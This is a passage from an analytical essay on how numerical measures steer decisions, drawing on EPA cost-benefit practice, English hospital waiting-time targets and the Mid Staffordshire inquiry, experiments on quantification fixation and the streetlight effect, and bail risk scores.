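The savings use a discount rate of 3 per cent a year and include thirty years of fuel, so the two columns don't cover the same period. The case with the dirtier air looks better in dollars. EPA acknowledges that the extra emissions create "disbenefits" but doesn't subtract them from the $87 million. *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air* reports that the agency's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2024), written for a stricter proposal, had put the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year.

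EPA denies that it now values health at nothing. "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering or not valuing the human health impact," a spokeswoman told the *Los Angeles Times* in *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings from key air pollution* (2026). ABC News (2026) reported that the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, wrote that EPA would still consider lives saved when setting limits. But in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026), the law professor Richard Revesz argued that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore when costs have a concrete one.

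Events since then favour Revesz. Slate's *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), a hostile commentary from August, lists later decisions in which EPA gave health benefits no value. They include the repeal of one vehicle-emission rule, the delay of another, and rules for coal and oil power plants and for wood products. Slate also reports that EPA has extended the practice to other pollutants and no longer estimates how many deaths or hospital stays a rule would prevent. Officials can consider deaths without putting a dollar value on them, but this is much harder without an estimate of how many there would be.

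The missing figures may not have caused the looser rules, since this administration wanted to deregulate and might have done so even with the old figures. The courts also don't prescribe a method for the analysis. Jeff Holmstead, who ran EPA's air office under George W. Bush, says in a statement reproduced in Bracewell (2026) that the agency must consider both costs and benefits, but that no enforceable rule specifies how. EPA announced the omission and defended it in public, so this case is more open than the clinic official's. But it doesn't fit deliberate simplification either, because EPA denies having decided that the health effects are unimportant.

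The reply to Tribe also has a limit, because an unpriced effect counts as zero only when the total of costs and benefits decides the outcome. Another air-pollution case shows this. In 2024 EPA lowered the national limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre, and under President Trump it asked a federal appeals court to strike the new limit down. *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule* (King, 2026) reports that the court refused in June 2026. According to The Coffman Chronicle's *Appeals Court Rejects Trump EPA Bid to Abandon Biden Soot Pollution Rule*, the judges held that the Clean Air Act bases these limits on public health, and they rejected the argument that EPA had to consider costs. Health needs no price in this case because the law does not let a total decide. The Yavapai's land had no agreed price either, and it survived because a vote, a long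 campaign and a choice between plans counted for more than a total.

### Circular A-4 and break-even analysis

Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in 2003, gives American regulators guidance on effects that nobody can price. The Biden administration replaced it with a revised version in November 2023, and President Trump ordered the 2003 text back into force in January 2025. EPA says in its turbine analysis that it followed the 2003 text.

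Under the circular, agencies should state effects in dollars where they can, in physical quantities such as tons or cases of illness where they can't, and failing that, in a description. The circular warns that the option with the largest net benefit in dollars is not necessarily the best one, and that agencies should use professional judgment about how much the effects without dollar values matter. An executive order that EPA also quotes calls such effects "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

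If the unpriced effects are likely to be important, the circular recommends a break-even analysis, which calculates how much they would have to be worth for the rule's benefits to equal its costs. For example, if a rule costs $100 million a year and has priced benefits of $70 million, its unpriced effects must together be worth at least $30 million a year to justify it. An official who looked only at the priced totals would see a loss of $30 million and reject the rule.

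Officials only have to decide whether U is large enough to justify the rule, not estimate it exactly. If the unpriced effect is clearer air over a region of two million people, they have to judge whether it is worth $15 a year to each person, which many officials could do with some confidence. If the rule also has an unpriced cost, such as the loss of a historic building, the clearer air has to be worth $30 million more than the building. This is similar to finding the range of weights that kept site B ahead in the clinic example. A clerk can check the arithmetic, and whoever decides that U is large enough has to say so openly.

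The turbine rule could have had a break-even figure too. In EPA's lower case, the efficient turbines that companies build in any one year save about $10.4 million over thirty years at a 3 per cent discount rate, after the extra cost of buying them. This is equivalent to about $532,000 a year. They also emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If the extra emissions last as long as the fuel savings, the looser limit is worthwhile only if each ton does less than about $11,300 of harm ($532,000 divided by 47). At a 7 per cent discount rate, the threshold is about $8,800. EPA could have published this threshold without claiming precision about asthma or early deaths, and doctors and economists could then have argued about whether the actual harm is above or below it.

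Break-even analysis would not have satisfied the Yavapai, because it still requires someone to judge whether the land is worth at least a certain sum. In *Ways Not to Think About Plastic Trees*, Tribe describes a variant that comes closer, which he calls "shadow pricing". The analyst describes the intangible concern in words, treats it as a constraint that every plan must meet, and calculates what meeting it would cost. For the Orme Dam, the analyst would have calculated how much more Arizona would have to pay to get the same water and flood protection without flooding the reservation. Officials would still have had to decide whether to pay the extra amount, and Tribe did not think any method could spare them that decision.

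## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

In the 2000s the British government used numerical targets to steer the daily work of about 600 health organisations in England, and managers could lose their jobs over bad figures. Many of the most important targets concerned waiting times. Long waits had been a problem in the National Health Service (NHS) for forty years, and they are among the easiest things in medicine to check, since only the start and end times are needed.

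### Stars and sackings

From 2001 the Department of Health gave each organisation a yearly rating of up to three stars for its results on about fifty kinds of target. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and compares it with Soviet production quotas. The best-known target gave accident and emergency (A&E) departments four hours from a patient's arrival to admit, transfer or discharge them. The share of patients for whom departments had to meet this limit rose every year.

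Hospitals with good ratings earned more freedom from inspection. Those that missed a target faced mounting pressure. The chief operating officer of Mid Staffordshire, a trust (an NHS body that runs hospitals) in the English Midlands, described this pressure to the *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2010). The local body that paid for the care and the regional health authority would ask what had gone wrong and what the hospital was doing about it. A Department of Health team also followed up hospitals with unusual results. She agreed that missing targets was "a sacking offence", though she later explained that she meant for board members. The inquiry's chairman, the barrister Robert Francis, still found her words instructive. He had no doubt that the pressure made people fear dismissal, whether or not they had reason to.

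The ambulance services show how much the threat mattered. Their target since 1996 had been to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 per cent. In 2002–03 this became a key target for their star ratings, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70 per cent.

### How much waits fell

In 2002, 23 per cent of patients at A&E departments in England spent more than four hours there. By April to June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming.

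England also did better than the rest of the United Kingdom. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services, but they did not shame hospitals with published ratings or tie ratings to sanctions. Bevan and Hood therefore treat the four countries as a natural experiment. At the end of March 2003, hardly anyone on an English waiting list had waited more than twelve months for a planned admission, compared with 10 per cent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Health budgets were growing in all four countries, so extra money does not easily explain the gap. The London School of Economics, where Bevan worked, quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the approach worked in England by making managers concentrate on waits.

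However, the organisations being rated supplied much of the data. One regulator found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times to bring them under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours.

Patient surveys offer an independent check on the A&E figures. Officially, 96 per cent of patients left within four hours in 2004/05, but only 77 per cent of surveyed patients said they had. Two years earlier, 69 per cent of surveyed patients said so. That is a rise of 8 percentage points, compared with about 18 in the official figures over a similar period. The two sources don't cover exactly the same months, and people may misremember how long they waited, but the improvement was probably real and smaller than hospitals reported.

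### Two tasks, one of them measured

Even if hospitals reported every wait accurately, they might have shortened waits by neglecting other work. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard analysis of this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991).

In a simple version of their model, an employee spends m hours on a task that her employer can measure and u hours on one that he can't. The burden of her effort is C(m + u), so an extra hour is equally tiring on either task. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of b for each measured hour.

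- If b is zero, she has no financial reason to prefer either task. Most people like some work for its own sake, so she works until another hour would be a burden and divides her time as her employer asks.
- If b is positive, an extra hour on the measured task earns b, while an extra hour on the other earns nothing and is just as tiring. She therefore moves all her hours to the measured task.

In this version, any bonus causes the problem, however small. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a flat salary, even if he can measure the other task perfectly.

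Real employees have consciences, so this example assumes that a nurse spends at least some time on unmeasured care, whatever her hospital rewards. Her measured task is getting patients through within the time limit, and her unmeasured task is feeding, washing and listening to them. If she spends time m on the measured task and u on the unmeasured one, the value of her day is 10 × √(m × u), which is zero if she neglects either task entirely.

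| Case | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Total hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Bonus on the measured task | 11 | 1 | 12 | about 33 |
| Same bonus, unmeasured care protected | 7 | 5 | 12 | about 59 |
| Flat pay, waits neglected | 1 | 9 | 10 | 30 |

With the bonus, the nurse works two hours longer and more than doubles her measured work, but the value of her day falls by a third. A manager who saw only the measured hours would think the bonus was a great success.

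The other two cases show when a target can help. If the nurse works two extra measured hours without reducing her unmeasured care, the value rises to 59. In that twelve-hour day, the bonus does harm only if her unmeasured care falls below about 2.7 hours. If she used to spend one hour in ten on reducing waits, a target that leads her to split the ten hours evenly raises the value from 30 to 50. Defenders of the English targets can reasonably argue that many hospitals were in the second position after forty years of long waits.

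Targets also pulled whole hospitals towards measured work, though the English system relied more on fear than on bonuses. The eye department of a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years, according to the parliamentary report that Bevan and Hood cite. New patients did get their appointments sooner, so an audit of the waiting times would not have uncovered the harm.

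### What the board of Mid Staffordshire watched

The Mid Staffordshire trust ran Stafford Hospital and the smaller Cannock Chase Hospital. Francis examined the care they gave between January 2005 and March 2009, and 966 members of the public contacted his inquiry. Of the 33 cases it heard in person, 22 involved serious concerns about continence care, such as staff leaving patients in soiled sheets or on commodes for far too long. About half of the patients and families who testified described problems with food and drink. Staff put meals out of patients' reach and later took them away untouched.

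These witnesses came forward themselves, so their accounts can't show what proportion of patients suffered in this way. A substantial minority of those who wrote in had only praise. But many of the witnesses had complained before the scandal became public, and their accounts agree closely. Francis was struck by how many of the accounts concerned basic nursing rather than clinical errors.

The board gave high priority to national targets, especially the four-hour limit. A former director who had come from industry called breaches of it "a particular hobby horse of mine". The managers also gave much of their attention to money. The trust had to cut £10 million from its spending, and it reduced its staff after a risk assessment that Francis found superficial. A new director of nursing saw in December 2006 that the trust needed to review its staffing, but the review was not complete until March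 2008. It showed that the hospital had already had too few nurses when it made the cuts.

The board heard little about what this meant for patients. It received reports on the general themes of complaints, but these were too broad to be informative. Francis found no evidence that the substance of the complaints reached the board. Its members were shocked when they finally met Cure the NHS, a group that represented patients and their families.

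This fits the definition of narrowing, since nobody on the board had decided that feeding patients was unimportant. Official guidance was for directors to set strategy and stay out of operational detail, and Francis thought they may have applied this too rigidly. Much of what the directors missed was easy to observe, unlike the residents' trust in the clinic example. Kindness is harder to measure, but any visitor could see whether a patient could reach her water, and the hospital trust could have counted untouched meals.

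It is harder to say how much of the neglect the targets caused. Francis concluded that the drive to meet the four-hour limit damaged care in A&E, and there was persuasive evidence of attempts to fabricate records. The need to free beds for A&E patients also put pressure on the wards to discharge people. But every English hospital faced the same limit, and the shortage of nurses explains the neglect on the wards more directly. The target probably contributed there mainly because, like the budget, it took up managers' attention.

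### What the outside bodies saw

In 2002 a regulator, the Commission for Health Improvement, reported that the trust lacked effective clinical governance, meaning the arrangements for keeping care safe and improving it. The trust had not fixed this by 2005.

Mid Staffordshire's other supervisors were mainly interested in the same figures as its board. A former director recalled that any health authority would focus on targets in a meeting. In February 2008 Monitor, the regulator of foundation trusts, made Mid Staffordshire a foundation trust, which gave it more independence from the government. The board had vouched for the quality of the trust's care when it applied. Francis did not believe that the directors had meant to deceive anyone, but he thought that they had profoundly misunderstood their responsibilities and seemed to have looked at processes instead of outcomes. The accounting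 scholar Michael Power attributes the same habit to auditing in general.

A month after Monitor's approval, the Healthcare Commission began an investigation and interviewed more than 300 people. WiredGov's *Healthcare Commission highlights “appalling” emergency care at Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) reports that the Commission found deficiencies at "virtually every stage" of emergency care.

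Francis then chaired a second inquiry, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), which concluded that an unhealthy culture had pervaded the whole system of oversight. Ann Abraham, a former ombudsman for NHS complaints, told the inquiry that the service tended to judge itself by its own measures of success. A second check is of little use if it relies on the same figures as the first. Bevan and Hood describe this weakness in Soviet industry, where supervisors depended on the same indicators as the factories and so connived at false reports.

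### The disputed deaths

The Healthcare Commission began its investigation because of mortality statistics. A hospital's standardised mortality ratio compares how many of its patients died with how many a statistical model predicts would die among patients of similar age and diagnosis. A high ratio may reflect poor care, but it may also mean that the patients were sicker than their records showed or that clerks miscoded their illnesses. Bevan and Hood call such measures "tin openers", which give a reason to investigate, as opposed to "dials", which can be read directly.

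The trust was too ready to accept procedural explanations for its poor figures, so it did not investigate them hard enough. Sir Bruce Keogh, a heart surgeon with long experience of such data, told the second inquiry that academics could argue about the ratios while somebody went to check whether there was a real problem.

The Birmingham Post reported that between 400 and 1,200 more people had died at the hospital from 2005 to 2008 than expected. An excess over a statistical prediction doesn't show which patients better care would have saved, and the number of avoidable deaths could be above or below that range. Francis described the debate about mortality statistics as continuing. The patients' accounts are strong evidence of bad care whatever the true number.

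Francis drew the lesson that "people must always come before numbers", but the board neglected figures without targets as well as patients' complaints. The mortality ratio should have prompted it to look harder, and an earlier count of nurses would have shown that the staff cuts were dangerous.

### Whether shorter waits meant worse care

Bevan and Hood's comparison of the four countries covers waiting times and says little about quality. In a shorter article, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they point out that much of health care had no usable data on clinical quality. When a hospital met its targets, an official could not tell whether all its care was good, whether care without a target had got worse, or whether the figures were false. One study they cite found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care. This makes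 the stars a poor guide to quality, but it doesn't suggest that hospitals with more stars gave worse care.

Economists later examined quality more directly. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), Propper, Sutton and colleagues compared England with Scotland and found that the targets had shortened waits for planned treatment without diverting activity from less closely monitored care or leaving patients in worse health at discharge. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Gruber, Hoe and Stoye estimated that the four-hour limit shortened affected patients' waits by about twenty minutes and reduced their mortality by 14 per cent, although it also led doctors to admit more people.

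This is better evidence of the targets' average effect than one exceptionally bad hospital, and it counts against the view that measuring waits generally made care worse. But care could improve on average and still fail disastrously at Stafford. Such studies also rely on what hospitals routinely record, such as deaths and admissions. If a patient went without help to drink for two days and then went home alive, those records probably wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

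### The targets today

The star ratings ended in 2005, but the four-hour limit remains. In 2010 the government reduced the required share of patients from 98 to 95 per cent, and England last reached that level in July 2015. NHS England, which oversees the service, has since set lower interim goals, including 82 per cent by March 2027. The long decline suggests that a target can redirect a hospital's effort but not make up for a lack of beds and staff.

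In September 2025 NHS England also began publicly ranking hospitals again, in quarterly league tables. As under the star ratings, the best performers are to get more freedom, and senior managers of persistently poor ones may lose pay. The scores cover safety and patients' experience as well as waits and finances, so they could help officials notice some of what the board at Stafford missed.

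## Experiments on how numbers and available data steer choices

In Vietnam, at the EPA and at Stafford Hospital, people had other reasons to favour what they could count, such as a superior's known tastes, a policy of deregulation or the fear of dismissal. So these cases can't show how much the numbers themselves influenced decisions. Tribe did not test his claim that people give figures too much weight compared with vaguer considerations, but psychologists have since tested it. Other experiments cover earlier stages of a decision, when people search for options or write down what they want.

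### The same facts in numbers and in words

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In the simplest one, 1,000 people imagined choosing between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, while Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and the other half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols. Everyone knew that prices ran from $100 to $500 and ratings from 1 to 5, so they could work out what each symbol stood for.

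When the ratings were given in numbers, 51.6 per cent of people chose Hotel Luxe, compared with 33.0 per cent when the prices were given in numbers. Everyone saw the same hotels, and random assignment spread the people who like luxury evenly across the two groups, so the gap of 18.6 percentage points comes from the format.

The table gives the results of seven of the experiments. Each row covers one of the two options, and "better attribute" means the attribute on which that option was better than the other.

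| Choice | People | Format of the other attribute | Chose it with its better attribute in numbers | Chose it with its worse attribute in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 1,000 | Symbols | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Summer intern | 1,000 | Letter grades | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site | 1,000 | Words | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Promotion | 1,000 | Words | 44.2% | 21.8% |
| Hiring, with a cash bonus | 1,000 | Bar graph | 66.5% | 54.5% |
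| Charity, in person | 701 | Bar graph | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity, national sample | 602 | Bar graph | 56.0% | 25.9% |

Students know what an A means, and participants in the conference-site experiment had a key that gave the exact score behind each phrase. This makes it less likely that the results arose because a row of symbols or a phrase conveys less than a number.

The promotion experiment also had such a key, and it included two further groups of about 500 people each. One engineer had a 95 per cent chance of advancing and a 70 per cent chance of staying with the firm. The other had an 80 per cent chance of advancing and a 90 per cent chance of staying. When both attributes were in words, 32.7 per cent chose the first engineer, and when both were in numbers, 27.9 per cent did. The difference is not statistically reliable. Choices shifted only when one attribute was in words and the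 other in numbers, and then more people chose the engineer who was better on the attribute given as a number.

Chang and colleagues call this pull "quantification fixation". They favour an explanation based on "comparison fluency", or how easily people can judge how far apart two options are. It is easier to see that 95 is 15 more than 80 than to judge the distance between "almost certain" and "very good chance".

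If they are right, awkward numbers should influence choices less. They asked 2,000 people to choose between two plans for a park, one more beneficial to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same fractions written as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy scores, 84.1 per cent chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given in numbers, and 75.0 per cent did when efficiency was. With the awkward scores, the figures were 72.7 and 78.4 per cent respectively, so the effect reversed slightly.

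In the national sample, the effect was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, but scores on a numeracy test made no clear difference. Chang and colleagues also tested rival explanations, including that people assume an attribute must matter if someone has measured it. The results did not support that explanation. In a choice of restaurants, about the same share of people called cost the more important attribute whether cost or travel time was given in numbers.

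In the hiring experiment, participants earned five cents for every trivia question their chosen worker had answered correctly. They saw each candidate's scores in a maths game and in a game about judging angles, and the maths score better predicted trivia performance. Participants who saw the angles score in numbers earned 26 cents on average, while those who saw the maths score in numbers earned 28 cents. So a number can improve a decision if it happens to describe the more informative attribute, but the attribute that is easiest to measure may not be the more informative one.

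Most of these choices were hypothetical and took about two minutes, and the real stakes were cents or a one-dollar donation. The team also advertised a vote on a $1,000 donation on Facebook and Instagram, but attracted only 236 of the 1,000 people it wanted. The gap in that vote was 12.7 points, similar to the others but not statistically significant at the usual threshold. All 21 experiments come from one team, though it registered its plans for each in advance. The team suggests that people may turn against numbers when quantifying something feels distasteful, as in moral choices. The Yavapai's reaction to the Orme Dam analysis would fit that.

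Still, these experiments are good evidence for the psychological step in Tribe's argument. They also bear on the EPA's turbine analysis, which mixes dollars and words in the way that distorted people's choices. People chose much more consistently when everything was in numbers or everything was in words. The experiments don't show which of the two a regulator should prefer, because Chang and colleagues knew the correct number behind every phrase, while an agency that puts a figure on clean air or a valley does not.

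### The streetlight effect

The philosopher Abraham Kaplan tells of a drunkard who dropped his house key some distance from a lamp but searches for it under the lamp because it is lighter there. Kaplan thought that behavioural scientists wasted much of their effort in the same way. The joke is older than his version. Garson's *Joke* reproduces one from 1932 in which a Mr Snoop has lost a five-dollar bill in the next block.

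*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that sensible people with accurate information can act much like the foolish drunkard. In its model, several players choose among projects of unknown value in two periods. In each period, they choose in turn and learn what the chosen projects pay once everyone has chosen. Several players can choose the same project and each receives its full value, so nobody loses by sharing a discovery.

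One of the paper's examples has five players and five projects. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of paying 0, a 10 per cent chance of paying 6 and a 20 per cent chance of paying 15, so an untried project pays 3.6 on average (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 15).

If nobody knows anything about the projects, the players do best if each tries a different one. They earn 3.6 on average in the first period. The chance that at least one of the five projects pays 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. In the second period everyone can move to the best project found, and they earn about 11.0 on average.

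Now suppose that everyone learns at the start that one of the projects pays 6.

| Situation | First period | Second period | Total for that player |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information, all five explore | 3.6 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| One project known to pay 6, all choose it | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Same information, one player explores alone | 3.6 | 7.8 | 11.4 |
| Same information, each of four explorers | 3.6 | 11.3 | 14.9 |

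A player who explores alone gives up 2.4 in the first period for a one-in-five chance of finding a project that yields 9 more in the second. That chance is worth 1.8 to him on average, so he stays with the project that yields 6 and, like everyone else, would prefer that another player explore. But one player's exploring would be worth an average of 1.8 to each of the five players, or 9 in total, compared with the 2.4 he would give up.

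The last row shows that all five players could do better with the information than without it if they coordinated. If four agreed to explore while the fifth took the 6, the explorers would average 14.9 and the fifth player 17.3.

With these odds, the information leaves the group worse off only if the known project pays between about 5.5 and 7.5. If it paid less, the players would explore anyway. If it paid more, taking it twice would beat what they could expect without the information. Learning that one project pays nothing is less of a problem, because the players then try the other four and average about 13.5.

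Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model online in December 2024 with 180 participants, mostly students, from a pool in Vienna. Groups of five looked for gems in five mountains. In the main version, where players could share a mountain at no cost, 120 participants played 480 rounds. The results were:

| What players knew at the start | Group's earnings, as a share of the maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Found the top gem, when there was one |
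|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| A low-value gem | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| A medium-value gem | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| A high-value gem | 99% | 3% | 100% |

Knowing about the medium gem reduced groups' earnings by only about 5 per cent, because the gem paid off at once. These groups earned more in the first period but lost more than that gain in the second. The loss in discoveries was much larger. The model predicts that self-interested players who knew about the medium gem would explore none of the unknown mountains under the experiment's payoffs, but real groups still explored nearly half. More risk-averse participants were less likely to explore.

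Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, knowing about the medium gem no longer lowered earnings, though groups still explored less. When only the first player could earn, the information made no significant difference.

The paper's third part is about the search for genes that cause disease. In 1982 a study linked Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, to the gene APOA1. This moderately strong link drew researchers away from other candidates, and they did not find the gene responsible, ABCA1, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the cause in 1991.

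In a study of 4,760 diseases, those whose best lead before 2000 was middling were about 11 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough by 2019 than those with only weak leads, and their breakthroughs took 1.7 years longer on average. The paper's abstract gives 16 points, which is closer to its result for diseases that few scientists studied.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment. The database score that ranks the genes depends partly on how many sources support a link, so it measures attention as well as value. Some diseases may also have no strong gene to find, although Hoelzemann and colleagues found similar delays when they looked only at diseases that eventually had a breakthrough. Another of their analyses, based on scientists' tendency to study genes shared with mice first because this is cheaper, found a much larger effect in the same direction. The size of that effect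 is hard to interpret because the comparison group includes diseases that had already had a breakthrough.

The streetlight effect influences which options people try, while quantification fixation influences how they weigh the options they have. A health authority could be subject to both. Suppose a clinic in a shopping street has attracted a moderate number of patients, as recorded in its attendance register. Other authorities may copy it for years without anyone trying a clinic in a school or a church. All the figures they rely on would be correct, so checking them more carefully would not help.

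### Objectives people forget to list

A health authority can leave residents' trust out of its request because nobody can check it. It can also just forget. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied how completely people can say what they want from a decision that matters to them. In each of three studies, participants went through the same steps:

1. They listed every objective that was relevant to the decision.
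2. They read a master list of about thirty possible objectives and ticked those that mattered to them.
3. They matched the ticked objectives to their own list, which showed which ones they had left out.
4. They ranked or rated the importance of the objectives.

In the first two studies, business students were asked how they would choose a business school, a choice they had all recently made. The 62 students in the first study ticked an average of 13.6 objectives but had thought of only 6.0 of these themselves, and 71 per cent had not thought of at least one of their own top five.

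These students ranked the objectives straight after the matching, so they might have favoured the ones they had thought of themselves. In the second study, 70 students therefore chose their ten most important objectives and ranked them about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which were their own. This time 35 per cent had not listed the objective they ranked first.

The participants in the third study were 28 students who were choosing a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. On average, they still missed 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they later ticked. They rated the importance of the missed objectives at 6.8 on a nine-point scale, and the ones they had listed at 7.4.

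The students do not seem to have approved every reasonable objective they were shown. Bond and colleagues included one that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it only 2.9. Omissions may also have been undercounted, because the matching was generous. One student claimed to have covered "opportunities to interact with senior managers" by listing a multicultural group of coworkers. However, the samples are small and consist entirely of business students, and the studies don't show that anyone made a worse choice because of an omission. A student who forgets to write down "is enjoyable to do" may still notice at the interview that the job sounds dull.

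A written criterion gives people less chance to correct themselves in this way. If an official lists six objectives and an AI system optimises those six, it leaves out a seventh that the official might have remembered during an interview. The criterion may then be incomplete before anyone has asked which of its parts can be checked. Bond and colleagues' master list for internships included pay as well as pride and enjoyment, but they did not sort the omissions by how easy they were to measure. Their results therefore don't show that people forget considerations that require judgment more often than others.

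In a later paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) say people miss objectives because they don't think broadly enough about the range of objectives or deeply enough within the range they do consider. In three further experiments, people listed more objectives, of no lower quality, when they saw the names of categories. Challenging them to do better and warning them that important objectives were missing also helped.

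### From individuals to institutions

The 2008 paper includes one company case, Seagate Software, which its parent company had put together from about a dozen smaller firms. In 1995 Keeney interviewed twelve of its executives. He asked each one for the new company's objectives, prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, and later sent them their lists to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named 14, or 36 per cent, and only one named more than half.

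This suggests that asking an institution's members separately and combining their answers can produce a fuller list of objectives than any member would give alone. But Keeney built the list of 39 from the executives' own answers, so it leaves out anything all twelve missed. All of them had objectives for the software business itself, half had objectives for its customers, and only one mentioned society. A combined list from people with the same job may have much the same gaps as each person's own list. If a single official writes the request to an AI system, the institution also loses the benefit of combining answers.

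Players in the streetlight experiment were in groups, but they could not talk to each other and had no manager. An institution with five teams can order four of them to explore, which makes everyone better off in the example above. The result therefore applies less to a well-run laboratory than to a field of separate institutions, such as hospitals or research groups that can read each other's results. Hoelzemann and colleagues warn that AI systems trained on uneven historical data may reproduce the effect. They contrast this with AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions also cover areas that researchers have neglected.

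It is less clear how quantification fixation carries over to institutions. A committee has more than two minutes to decide, and its members can ask for both attributes in the same format. Experiments with risk scores in courts come closer to institutional practice, since the people deciding are often professionals. But an institution can also make the effect worse. Participants in the experiments always saw the attribute described in words, whereas the Stafford board saw patients' complaints only as general themes. The effect was strongest in people who felt comfortable with numbers, as the analysts who prepare a board's figures probably do. Officials also have to defend their choices to others, which may draw them to numbers even if they weigh the verbal information properly themselves. None of these experiments tested that motive, although Porter's history suggests that it was the main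 one at the Corps of Engineers.

None of them tested advice from an AI system either. A language model could remind an official of objectives she had forgotten, much as the master list reminded the students. If she asked, it could also score residents' trust at 7 out of 10. Her table would then have numbers in both columns, which might remove the distortion that Chang and colleagues found. But unless the model had some basis for the 7, the score would be arbitrary, and giving an arbitrary number to something that can't easily be measured is part of the second of Yankelovich's four steps.

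## Risk scores in bail decisions

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Many courts now give the judge a risk score, a number calculated from the defendant's record that estimates how likely he is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if released. The judge then weighs this number alongside her other reasons, which are all in words. Participants in Chang and colleagues' study were in a similar position when they chose hotels, but a judge has professional training, and her decision may keep someone in jail for months.

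### What a judge weighs and what a score predicts

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, describe pretrial detention as a balance between competing goals. Courts have reason to jail defendants so that they return for trial and commit no crimes in the meantime. They have reason to release defendants because jail takes away their liberty, makes it harder for them to prepare a defence, and causes hardship for them and their families. Detention is also associated with longer prison sentences, sexual abuse and worse job prospects. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) notes that the law requires judges to balance the risks against the cost of incarceration.

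Statutes had already narrowed this balance somewhat before any court used a score. The federal Bail Reform Act of 1984 requires judges to consider a defendant's job and family ties, but mainly as evidence of whether he will return to court, not because he would lose the job if jailed. For many years, New York law limited judges to considering whether the defendant would return.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool, gives a defendant three scores, which rate the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. The scores depend on nine factors covering the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past missed hearings and age. The arithmetic is simple enough for a clerk to check. On the score for missing court, a defendant with another charge pending (1 point), a past conviction (1) and two missed hearings in the last two years (4)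 has 6 of 7 possible points, which puts him at level 5 of 6.

None of the nine factors concerns how detention would affect the defendant or anyone who depends on him. The PSA also leaves out race and gender, but that does not settle whether its use is fair. Green and Chen point out that past and present discrimination has left Black Americans with higher measured risks of arrest, so giving risk more weight in decisions will tend to put more of them in jail.

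A score that leaves these matters to the judge does not by itself narrow her decision, but courts often turn scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a fixed formula that does this in Dane County, Wisconsin. The formula recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money, and it accounts for local resources and how much misbehaviour the county will tolerate. Somebody has therefore already traded risk against liberty for everyone at a given risk level before the judge learns anything about the particular defendant. This is a deliberate simplification if the county debated the trade-off openly, but it is closer to narrowing if officials copied it from elsewhere as a technical setting.

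### An experiment on bail and loans

Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves a judge's estimate of risk without changing her priorities. Green and Chen tested this in May 2020 with 2,140 Americans recruited online. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to reject applications for government home-improvement loans. The loans were meant to help people on low incomes, so avoiding defaults was only one of the aims.

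The researchers built a risk tool for each setting. Given one defendant who later missed court or was arrested again and one who did not, the bail tool would rate the first as riskier about 67 per cent of the time, similar to the tools courts use. It showed a percentage and did not recommend a decision.

Someone who jails more people may care more about risk or may just think the defendants more dangerous, so comparing decisions with and without the tool could not show which of these had changed. Asking each participant for both an estimate and a decision would have made everyone think about risk. So three-quarters of the participants made decisions, and the other quarter only estimated risk. Half of each group saw the tool's output. Green and Chen used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant as the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

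| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants: average perceived risk | 40.6% | 38.9% |
| Defendants: share detained | 44.5% | 42.1% |
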